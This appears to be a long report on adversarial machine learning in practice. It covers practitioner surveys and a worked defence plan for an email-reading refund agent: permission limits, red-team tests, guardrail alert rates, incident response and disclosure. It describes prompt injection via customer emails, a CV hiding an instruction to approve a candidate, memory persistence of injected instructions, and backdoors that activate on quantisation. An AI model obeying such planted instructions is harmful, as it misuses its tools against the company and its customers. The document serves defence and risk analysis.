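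Participants lacked an incentive to defend against these attacks because projects had tight deadlines and clients did not ask for protection. Only one participant, who worked in defence intelligence, had assignments that explicitly included it, and that team still often had to persuade its data suppliers that the threat was real. This participant estimated that a proper defence would take three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year.

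These reasons reinforce one another. A team that never tests its model has no evidence of risk to show its manager, so it is unlikely to get time or money for testing.

Grosse and colleagues found that organisations with more protective measures tended to have experienced more circumventions, to expect more attacks and to have used AI for longer. These measures included documentation and incident plans as well as technical defences. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether incidents led companies to add protection or better-protected companies noticed more incidents.

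### How much access attackers really get

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what outsiders could see, query or change in their AI systems. They then compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers. The survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

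Each of the six attack types studied was possible against at least one respondent's system. Outsiders had the access needed for black-box evasion in 34.6 per cent of cases, but for white-box evasion in only 4.1 per cent. These percentages are of all 271 respondents, including those who skipped a question, so the shares among those who answered are somewhat higher.

Most robust accuracy scores for image classifiers assume that the attacker has white-box access, which few of these companies had knowingly allowed. However, the 4.1 per cent excludes attackers who steal a model. It also excludes transfer attacks, although 48.1 per cent of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, and an attacker could use a public one as a substitute for the fine-tuned version.

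The researchers also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that published attacks need.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
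| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on the query range that is rarest in practice, and recommend more work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. The existing research still applies to more systems than the rarity of that range suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever queries are unlimited. By these figures, it could run against 24.1 per cent of the systems. Cutting the requirement to 100 queries would raise that share only to 28.9 per cent. Getting well below 100 would help the attacker more, since another 15.5 per cent of respondents allow some number of queries below 100. The "unlimited" row probably applies to antivirus software that customers install on their own computers.

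Poisoning researchers had made even more generous assumptions about attackers' access. In 13 of 16 reviewed papers, the attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, and in the other three the attacker could alter more. At most 10.7 per cent of respondents took 10 to 30 per cent of their data from public sources, and 30.3 per cent used no public data. This does not make the companies safe, because Souly and colleagues' 250-document backdoor needed far less access than the older papers assumed.

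The survey also weakens the most common reason for ignoring poisoning, which is that outsiders cannot access the training data. At least 42 per cent of the respondents who said this about their own data had collected some of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before the company collected it.

Two other answers affect which laboratory results a company can use. More than half of respondents had models with 1,000 or fewer numerical inputs, far fewer than an ImageNet classifier, so tiny changes have fewer inputs over which to add up. 35.8 per cent needed results in real time, which would make randomised smoothing hard to use.

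### What newer studies add

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and, separately, 15 students. Their results mostly agree with the earlier ones. About two-thirds of the professionals thought that security measures would mainly affect a model's accuracy, and five had found security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. The researchers recruited some of the professionals through a conference in 2023, so the survey may not be good evidence of how attitudes have changed since Mink and colleagues' interviews.

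Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no such difference. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, with six comparisons among only 12 people. Neither security result (p = 0.017 and 0.035) would pass the stricter threshold usually used for six tests, about 0.008. One of the machine learning results (p = 0.056) narrowly missed even the ordinary threshold of 0.05, so the two backgrounds may not differ much. In the 271-person survey, knowledge of AI security had no detectable relationship with how much access companies gave outsiders, possibly because the staff who are concerned aren't the ones who decide what a product exposes.

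Other recent studies are also small or address different questions. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) includes a survey with 14 responses. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews about how people create and use attack tests for language models, and notes that companies often keep this work confidential. None of these studies repeats the 271-person survey for language models, which would involve asking, for example, how many companies let an agent act on emails from strangers.

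### AI security programmes in 2026

Larger surveys of security staff cover management more than defences. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), written for the SANS Institute, a security training company, reports answers from 536 practitioners. Thirty-six per cent said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, almost unchanged from 35 per cent in 2025. Another 43 per cent were in the early stages of writing policies. Thirty per cent carried out security assessments or penetration tests of AI, and 63 per cent said they lacked a clear view of where their organisation used AI models and what those models exposed.

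In a separate survey of 57 senior security leaders, 50 per cent reported a formal programme. Bromiley treats the 14-point gap between the two groups as a real difference in perception. But with so few leaders surveyed, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 points, and the leaders may work for different organisations from the practitioners.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people. Its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of organisations have a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk*, only 20 per cent said they had a process for shutting down or overriding an AI system that went wrong, and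 39 per cent did not know whether they had one.

These figures suggest that many organisations would respond slowly if someone poisoned a model or hijacked an agent. They are a poor guide to how many organisations test their models against attack, because an AI policy may only tell employees which chatbots they can use, and a careful engineering team may run tests without any formal policy. They also cannot be compared with the 2020 finding that 22 out of 25 organisations had no protection, because the questions are too different.

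Some organisations still seem to expect their AI suppliers to take care of robustness, as some did in 2020. In the SANS survey, 69 per cent of organisations assessed their suppliers' AI risks, but 47 per cent of the same group also trusted suppliers to manage those risks without an audit.

### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

Surveys often combine attacks that use AI against people, such as phishing emails written with a chatbot, with attacks on AI itself, such as poisoning a malware filter. Adversarial robustness tools are meant for the second kind and do very little about the first.

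The SANS report's most prominent figure on attacks is that 78 per cent of organisations had seen "AI-enabled attacks" in the past year (45 per cent confirmed, 33 per cent only suspected). Respondents could choose from techniques that included deepfakes (45 per cent), AI-generated phishing (44 per cent) and "adversarial attacks on AI models" (42 per cent). Only the last of these is an attack on AI. Elsewhere the report uses the 78 per cent figure to argue that "adversarial AI" has already arrived, so a reader could easily think that attackers had targeted the models of 78 per cent of organisations.

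Even the 42 per cent in the SANS survey is hard to interpret. Respondents only had to tick a box, and could have done so for anything from a stolen model to an employee's failed attempt to make a chatbot swear. The 3.6 per cent in the 2022 survey, by contrast, includes only attacks that people had described and researchers had checked. Some of the more than tenfold increase may still be real, since far more companies now use language models that anyone can try to jailbreak.

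Respondents also may not know whether an attack used AI, because a phishing email does not show who or what wrote it. In ISACA's survey of 681 professionals in Europe, 35 per cent could not say whether their organisation had suffered an AI-powered attack in the past year, according to Compare the Cloud's *One in three European organisations cannot confirm whether AI-powered attackers have hit* (2026).

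Percentages like these deserve even less weight when a vendor uses them to sell a product. Backslash Security, which sponsored the SANS survey, promotes it by citing the lack of visibility respondents reported and saying that existing types of security product were never built to inspect where the problem lies. The survey may still be honest, but a sponsor has more reason to pay for and publicise questions whose answers make its market look large, and people worried about a threat are more likely to complete a survey about it. The results also count people rather than organisations, so several respondents may be describing the same incident.

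Checking the replies to the 2022 survey greatly lowered the estimate of how many companies had been attacked. From the first answer alone, a vendor could have claimed that attackers had beaten the AI systems of one company in six. After the researchers read the replies, the share with a plausible deliberate attack on machine learning was closer to one in fifty.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

Researchers can remove false reports by reading the replies, but they cannot recover missing ones. None of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, so a claim never to have suffered one would have been very weak evidence. The survey doesn't measure how many attacks practitioners miss. If they notice one successful attack in ten, the 3.6 per cent who described an attack in 2022 would suggest that roughly 36 per cent had experienced one. If they notice nearly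 all of them, the true figure is close to 3.6 per cent.

The 2024 survey tried to measure this by asking people to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Grosse and colleagues judged the answers too uninformative to use.

People also give opinions about threats they cannot have understood. The 2022 survey included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still considered it highly relevant to their work.

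Self-reports can also understate protection. A data scientist may say a model has no defences without knowing that another team limits queries or blocks suspicious accounts. Interviewing both the developer and the security lead, as Kumar and colleagues did in 2020, reduces this problem, but neither can report an attack that left no sign they would recognise.

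## How the tools fit into a security programme

To secure ordinary software, companies usually list what they run, work out who might attack it, test it before release, install patches, watch for signs of trouble and respond to attacks. Robustness tools help a lot with testing and much less with the other steps.

| Step | Ordinary software | What robustness tools supply | What the security team still has to do |
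|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List programs, versions and owners | Checks on model files the team already knows about | Find every model, prompt, data source and connected tool |
| Threat modelling | Decide who might attack, and how | Collections of known attacks to start from | Decide which attacks would harm this product |
| Testing | Scan for known flaws and hire penetration testers | Attack libraries, language model scanners and, for small models, verifiers | Write adaptive attacks and check the results |
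| Patching | Install the vendor's fix | Retraining and updated guardrails, which usually fix only part of the problem | Limit what a fooled model can do |
| Monitoring | Collect logs and investigate alerts | Guardrail alerts | Log the model's actions and pick out the real attacks |
| Response | Isolate the system, restore a clean copy and tell those affected | A way to rerun the attack after a fix | Everything else |

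Suppose the antivirus company adds a support agent, a language model that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies and can issue refunds. Another company supplies the model. An antivirus subscription costs $60, and legitimate refunds total about $2,000 a day.

The inventory for this agent would include the model's version, the prompt, any guardrail, the mailbox, the order database and the refund tool. The connections between them matter as much, because they determine what a hijacked agent could reach. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, includes both the parts and their connections in its inventory requirement.

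### Who might attack the support agent

An attacker might want an undeserved refund or another customer's data. Someone with a grudge might try to make the agent refund everybody. The company should assume that attackers can buy a subscription, study the agent's replies and send thousands of emails from different addresses. They control the text of each email, its attachments and the name on their own order. They cannot see the model's parameters, but the prompt may leak, so the defence should not rely on its secrecy.

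NIST (2025) gives each type of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.039 for compromising connected resources. If the company uses these identifiers in its threat model, test reports and incident records, staff can tell when they are discussing the same kind of attack.

The agent acts for the company, so instructions hidden in a customer's email count as prompt injection. A customer who falsely says that the product never worked is committing ordinary fraud. The agent may accept the false claim, as a human employee might, and no robustness tool would detect it. The company therefore needs the same fraud checks on claims the agent handles as on those its human staff handle.

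ETSI requires a new threat assessment whenever someone adds or changes a setting. For example, letting the agent open attachments would give attackers a new place to hide instructions.

### Limits on what the agent can do

A "confused deputy" is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls an agent's input has direct access to all the agent's tools. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

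A customer may ask about their own orders and request refunds on them, so the agent should be able to do no more than that while handling the customer's email. The company could enforce this with ordinary software outside the model:

- The agent sees only the orders on the sender's account, and the customer has to log in to confirm a request, because email addresses are easy to forge.
- Refunds go to the original payment method and never exceed the price paid.
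- Each order can have one refund, within 30 days of purchase.
- The agent can refund at most $3,000 a day in total. Staff handle any further requests.
- The agent can send email only to the customer who wrote.

Even an attacker who fully controlled the agent could then cause at most 50 wrongful refunds a day, all to people who had paid. The attacker would get back $60 for each subscription they had bought. The rule about payment methods matters because stolen money is harder to recover than money paid by mistake. Raff and colleagues make this point about loans, noting that an honest borrower may return a mistaken payment, while a criminal may already have moved it abroad. A refund by gift card would carry the same risk.

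Under these limits, a customer whose card has expired would have to wait for a member of staff, and an attacker could use up the daily allowance to delay everyone else's refunds. The limits also do not stop the agent making a false promise in an email. A CaMeL-style design, which fixes the agent's plan before any model reads the email, would not solve this either, because whether to grant a refund depends partly on what the email says.

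ETSI similarly requires companies to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs. David C goes further and says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The remaining risk is probably tolerable for the refund agent with these limits, but it would not be tolerable for an agent that could transfer any sum to any account.

### Tests before release and after each change

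The company could test the agent on a copy of the system with invented customers and a payment service that records refunds without paying them. Each test email would have a correct decision attached, so ordinary code could check whether the agent had issued a refund it should have refused. That avoids most of the evaluator errors that affect scanners. The company would need four kinds of test:

1. Send forbidden refunds straight to the payment service, without using the model. All of them should fail, and any that succeeds reveals an ordinary software bug.
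2. Run a scanner such as garak to look for known weaknesses.
3. Have people and an automated search attack the agent, with full knowledge of its defences and several hundred attempts at each goal.
4. Send 1,000 genuine customer emails and count the valid refunds that the agent refuses.

The company should decide what results it will accept before it sees them, because a team with a launch date could otherwise talk itself into accepting almost any result.

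For the third test, *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, offers a fuller procedure. The manual's eight phases are planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The persistence phase is easy to overlook. If the support agent keeps notes about each customer, an injected instruction could end up in the notes and affect later conversations, even after staff have deleted the original email.

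The last step in OWASP's *AI security testing* is a retest to check that the fixes worked. The company should also retest whenever the supplier updates the model or its own staff change the prompt, the guardrail or a tool. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again. It also recommends that developers let customers try new versions early and choose which version they use. Without a fixed version, the company might not know that the model has changed.

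Quantisation stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model can run on smaller hardware. NIST warns that an attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once it is quantised. Companies should therefore test the exact version they will run.

A retest needs enough attempts to show a real change. If two of 100 attack emails worked before an update and five of 100 worked afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance. A rise from 20 to 50 out of 1,000 would be clear evidence that the agent had become weaker. The company should keep these emails for comparison and add new attacks each time.

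### Why most alerts are false

David C recommends logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. He singles out failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries before an attack works. For example, if the payment service refuses three refunds for one customer in ten minutes, someone should look at that account. The logs should also record which versions of the model, prompt and guardrail were running, or staff may be unable to reproduce an attack. Because the logs will contain customers' private messages, they need protection too.

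The ETSI standard requires operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them, so a company could meet the requirement without anyone ever looking at its logs. The number of false alarms is one reason companies might not look.

Suppose the agent's traffic grows to a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A guardrail detects 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other requests. It raises 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in 100 is real. If each alert took three minutes to check, the company would need about 63 people working eight-hour shifts to get through a day's alerts.

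Catching every attack would add only ten real alerts, so reducing false alarms helps far more.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

Anthropic's latest classifiers reached 0.05 per cent on a narrower task. Screening customer emails with a guardrail is harder, because an angry customer's demand for a refund can look a lot like an attempt to manipulate the agent.

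The company could instead have the system respond to most alerts automatically. Whenever the guardrail flags an email, the system could disable the agent's refund tool but still let the agent reply. If a tenth of the wrongly flagged emails contained valid refund requests, about 1,000 customers a day would have to wait for staff. Handling those requests would be far less work than checking every alert.

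Staff could then investigate only flagged emails that also led to a refused refund. Suppose half of the 90 detected attacks led to a refused refund, but only one in 1,000 of the wrongly flagged emails did. Staff would have about 55 cases a day, 45 of them real attacks. The share of real attacks would probably be lower, because angry customers are more likely than others to ask for refunds they can't have. This method misses attacks that obtain a refund within the limits, so staff should also check a random sample of completed refunds.

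The total number of alerts is useful even if nobody reads the individual alerts. If attacks rose from 100 to 10,000 in a day, the total would rise from about 10,000 to 19,000, so staff would know that something had changed before they knew which emails were responsible.

### When an attack works

The company needs to decide in advance who can switch off refunds, including at night, without waiting for permission. Its response plan could have six steps:

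1. Switch off the refund tool and pass refund requests to staff. The agent can keep answering other questions if the attack does not affect its replies.
2. Save the logs and record which versions were running before anyone changes them.
3. Search for other emails that used the same technique and check what the agent did with them.
4. If an update caused the problem, return to the last version that passed the tests.
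5. Tell the model's supplier, any customers affected and, where the law requires it, the regulator.
6. Add the attack and variations on it to the tests, and switch refunds back on only after the agent passes.

ETSI requires companies to create, test and maintain an incident plan of this kind, and recommends that they be able to restore "a known good state". That is harder with a supplier's model than with ordinary software. The supplier may have withdrawn the old version, or the old version may have the same weakness. In either case, the company might have to run the agent without its ability to issue refunds for weeks, so it should make sure that staff could handle refunds themselves.

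Official guidance on incidents is still developing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting in May of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. (NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) The paper identifies future work, including updating NIST's general incident response guidelines, collecting evidence and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A company that buys a model should settle these responsibilities in its contract, including how quickly the supplier must respond during an attack.

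### No agreed severity score

Security teams have far more flaws to deal with than they can fix at once. They often decide which to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends partly on whether an attacker can use the flaw over the internet, what access they need first and how much harm it could do.

A weakness in a language model is hard to score this way. Suppose an injection technique works on 5 per cent of attempts. In an agent that only drafts replies for staff to check, it is a minor problem. In the support agent, each success might cost $60, and in an agent with unlimited access to the company's bank account, a success could be disastrous. CVSS lets customers adjust a score for their own circumstances, but the published score usually describes the flaw in general. CVSS also has no obvious way to record a 5 per cent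 success rate.

OWASP's (2025) guide to responding to AI incidents includes a severity matrix, which helps a company decide how urgently to react to an incident. Companies also need to rate flaws before anyone exploits them, but no score for AI flaws is as widely accepted as CVSS.

In the meantime, the company could record these facts about each flaw instead of combining them into one number: how many attempts the testers made, how often the attack worked, the worst action it could trigger and whether staff could reverse that action. A wrongful refund to a customer's card would rank below a leak of another customer's address, even if the refund attack worked ten times as often, because nobody can undo the leak.

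### No dependable fix

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts the logic of Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent set of basic statements cannot settle every question in arithmetic. Adding a statement to fill one gap leaves another. Similarly, a developer can update a guardrail to block a newly discovered prompt, but some other prompt will still get through.

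The proof does not show how to find such a prompt or how long it would take. It applies equally to a guardrail that attackers could beat in ten minutes and one that would take them ten years. It also has little bearing on the payment service's limits, which work without interpreting language. If the service correctly enforces a limit of $3,000 a day, no email can make it pay more.

Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating guardrails in response, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. His aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The support agent's refund limits help by reducing what an attacker can gain, because few people will put much effort into an attack that gets them $60.

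David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because so many websites depended on databases without protecting them. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies add language models to most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

ETSI also allows for problems that have no fix. It requires developers to provide patches "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they can't. If a developer can't remove a threat, it must tell the companies that run its system, and they must tell their users.

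### How to report a flaw in a model

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the vendor privately, gives it time to release a patch and then publishes the details. ETSI requires developers and operators of AI systems to publish a policy for receiving such reports. But a researcher who found an email that got an antivirus company's AI system to grant undeserved refunds might not know whom to tell. The fault could be in the company's prompt, the guardrail or the underlying model, and only the company could see all three.

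Publication is also riskier without a complete fix. The same text might work on other companies' agents, and Vassilev notes that hackers are usually quick to try an exploit on other systems with the same weakness. However, if nobody discloses the attack, those companies can't test their own products against it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a general description of the technique and share the exact text only with suppliers and operators who might be affected.

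Any report should include the model's version and settings, the number of attempts and successes, how the researcher judged success and which tools the model could use. Without these details, the supplier might try the attack five times, see it fail and conclude that the report was wrong. Such reports have no common format. After its workshop, NIST identified better sharing of information about incidents as one area for work.

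### Advice and its current versions

Nearly all the official guidance on robustness is voluntary. NIST states that its taxonomy has no legal force, and it deliberately leaves open how organisations should decide which AI systems to build or use, given the attacks the taxonomy describes. NIST does advise organisations to combine defences for models with ordinary secure software development, and to consider measures beyond adversarial testing when the stakes are high.

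The March 2025 edition is still the latest final version. NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft, by Vassilev and colleagues, concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately, so it should suit the support agent better than the current edition.

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is meant to help organisations add AI to their existing security programmes. It uses the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). Only one of its three focus areas concerns attacks on a company's own models. The other two cover using AI for defence and protecting against attackers who use AI. The profile is a preliminary draft from December 2025. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists further working sessions in April and May 2026 and gives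 the status as "reviewing comments".

The ETSI standard is more specific and is already final. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow the standard or must do so under a contract. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

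OWASP also publishes a ranking of the ten most serious risks for language model applications. According to Cyber Security News, the 2026 edition draws on 7,714 recorded incidents, and its main advice is to design the surrounding application to limit the damage a fooled model can do. Prompt injection remained first. But practitioners' votes counted for about 75 per cent of the ranking and incident data for 25 per cent, so the ranking is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of which attacks are most common.

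### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. After a postponement, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

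The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and names no tools. A provider could therefore run every attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and still have to explain why its level of protection was appropriate. Following the ETSI standard would be useful evidence of care, but would not alone prove compliance.

The support agent is probably not high-risk, because handling refunds is not among the listed uses. A system that ranks job applicants would be high-risk. From December 2027, a provider selling one in the EU would need to have dealt with attacks like David C's example of a CV containing a hidden instruction for a recruiter's language model to approve the candidate for interview.

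Other laws already apply to the support agent. If an attack exposed customers' personal data, the EU's data protection law would normally give the company 72 hours to tell the regulator. The company may also have to honour what the agent writes. Promptfoo cites Air Canada, which was held liable for advice its chatbot gave a customer. The company should also test what the agent says about refunds, because it could be held to a promised refund even if the payment service blocks the payment.

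Voluntary guidance can gain some legal weight. KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators may use NIST's profile as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. This is a consultancy's prediction, and the profile is still a draft. Even so, a company that ignored all such guidance would find it harder to defend its decisions after an attack.

### Specialists or the existing security team

The main argument for a specialist AI red team is that strong attacks on models take skill. A penetration tester skilled in networks may not know how to adapt an attack to a guardrail or notice when a gradient is useless. Promptfoo quotes NIST's guidance on generative AI, which links the quality of a red team's results to its members' background and expertise. ETSI recommends independent testers with technical skills relevant to the system. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, argues that traditional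 testing was not designed for systems that retrieve data, call tools and make their own decisions.

Specialists also have time to keep up with new attacks, and a team outside the product group has less reason to want the agent to pass. But a separate team can find weaknesses that nobody else feels responsible for fixing. It may also focus on clever prompts when lowering the refund limit would help most.

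Most of the work on the support agent is ordinary security work. The existing team knows how to restrict permissions, protect logs and respond to incidents, and it can get a payment service changed. NIST designed its profile to fit into existing programmes for similar reasons. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) has a section on what traditional and AI red teaming have in common. Cost is another reason to use the existing team, since few companies can keep several specialists busy testing one agent.

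Neither group has all the knowledge it needs. According to Promptfoo, OWASP recommends including AI engineers, security experts, and ethics or compliance staff. For the support agent, the company should add someone who handles refunds, because that person knows which excuses customers use and which mistakes cost the most.

The antivirus company would do best to make its existing security team responsible for the support agent and hire specialists to attack it before release and after major changes. It needs permanent specialists for its malware classifier, because criminals will keep trying to evade the classifier after every update. These specialists could also write automated tests for the support agent, which the security team could run whenever the model or the prompt changed.
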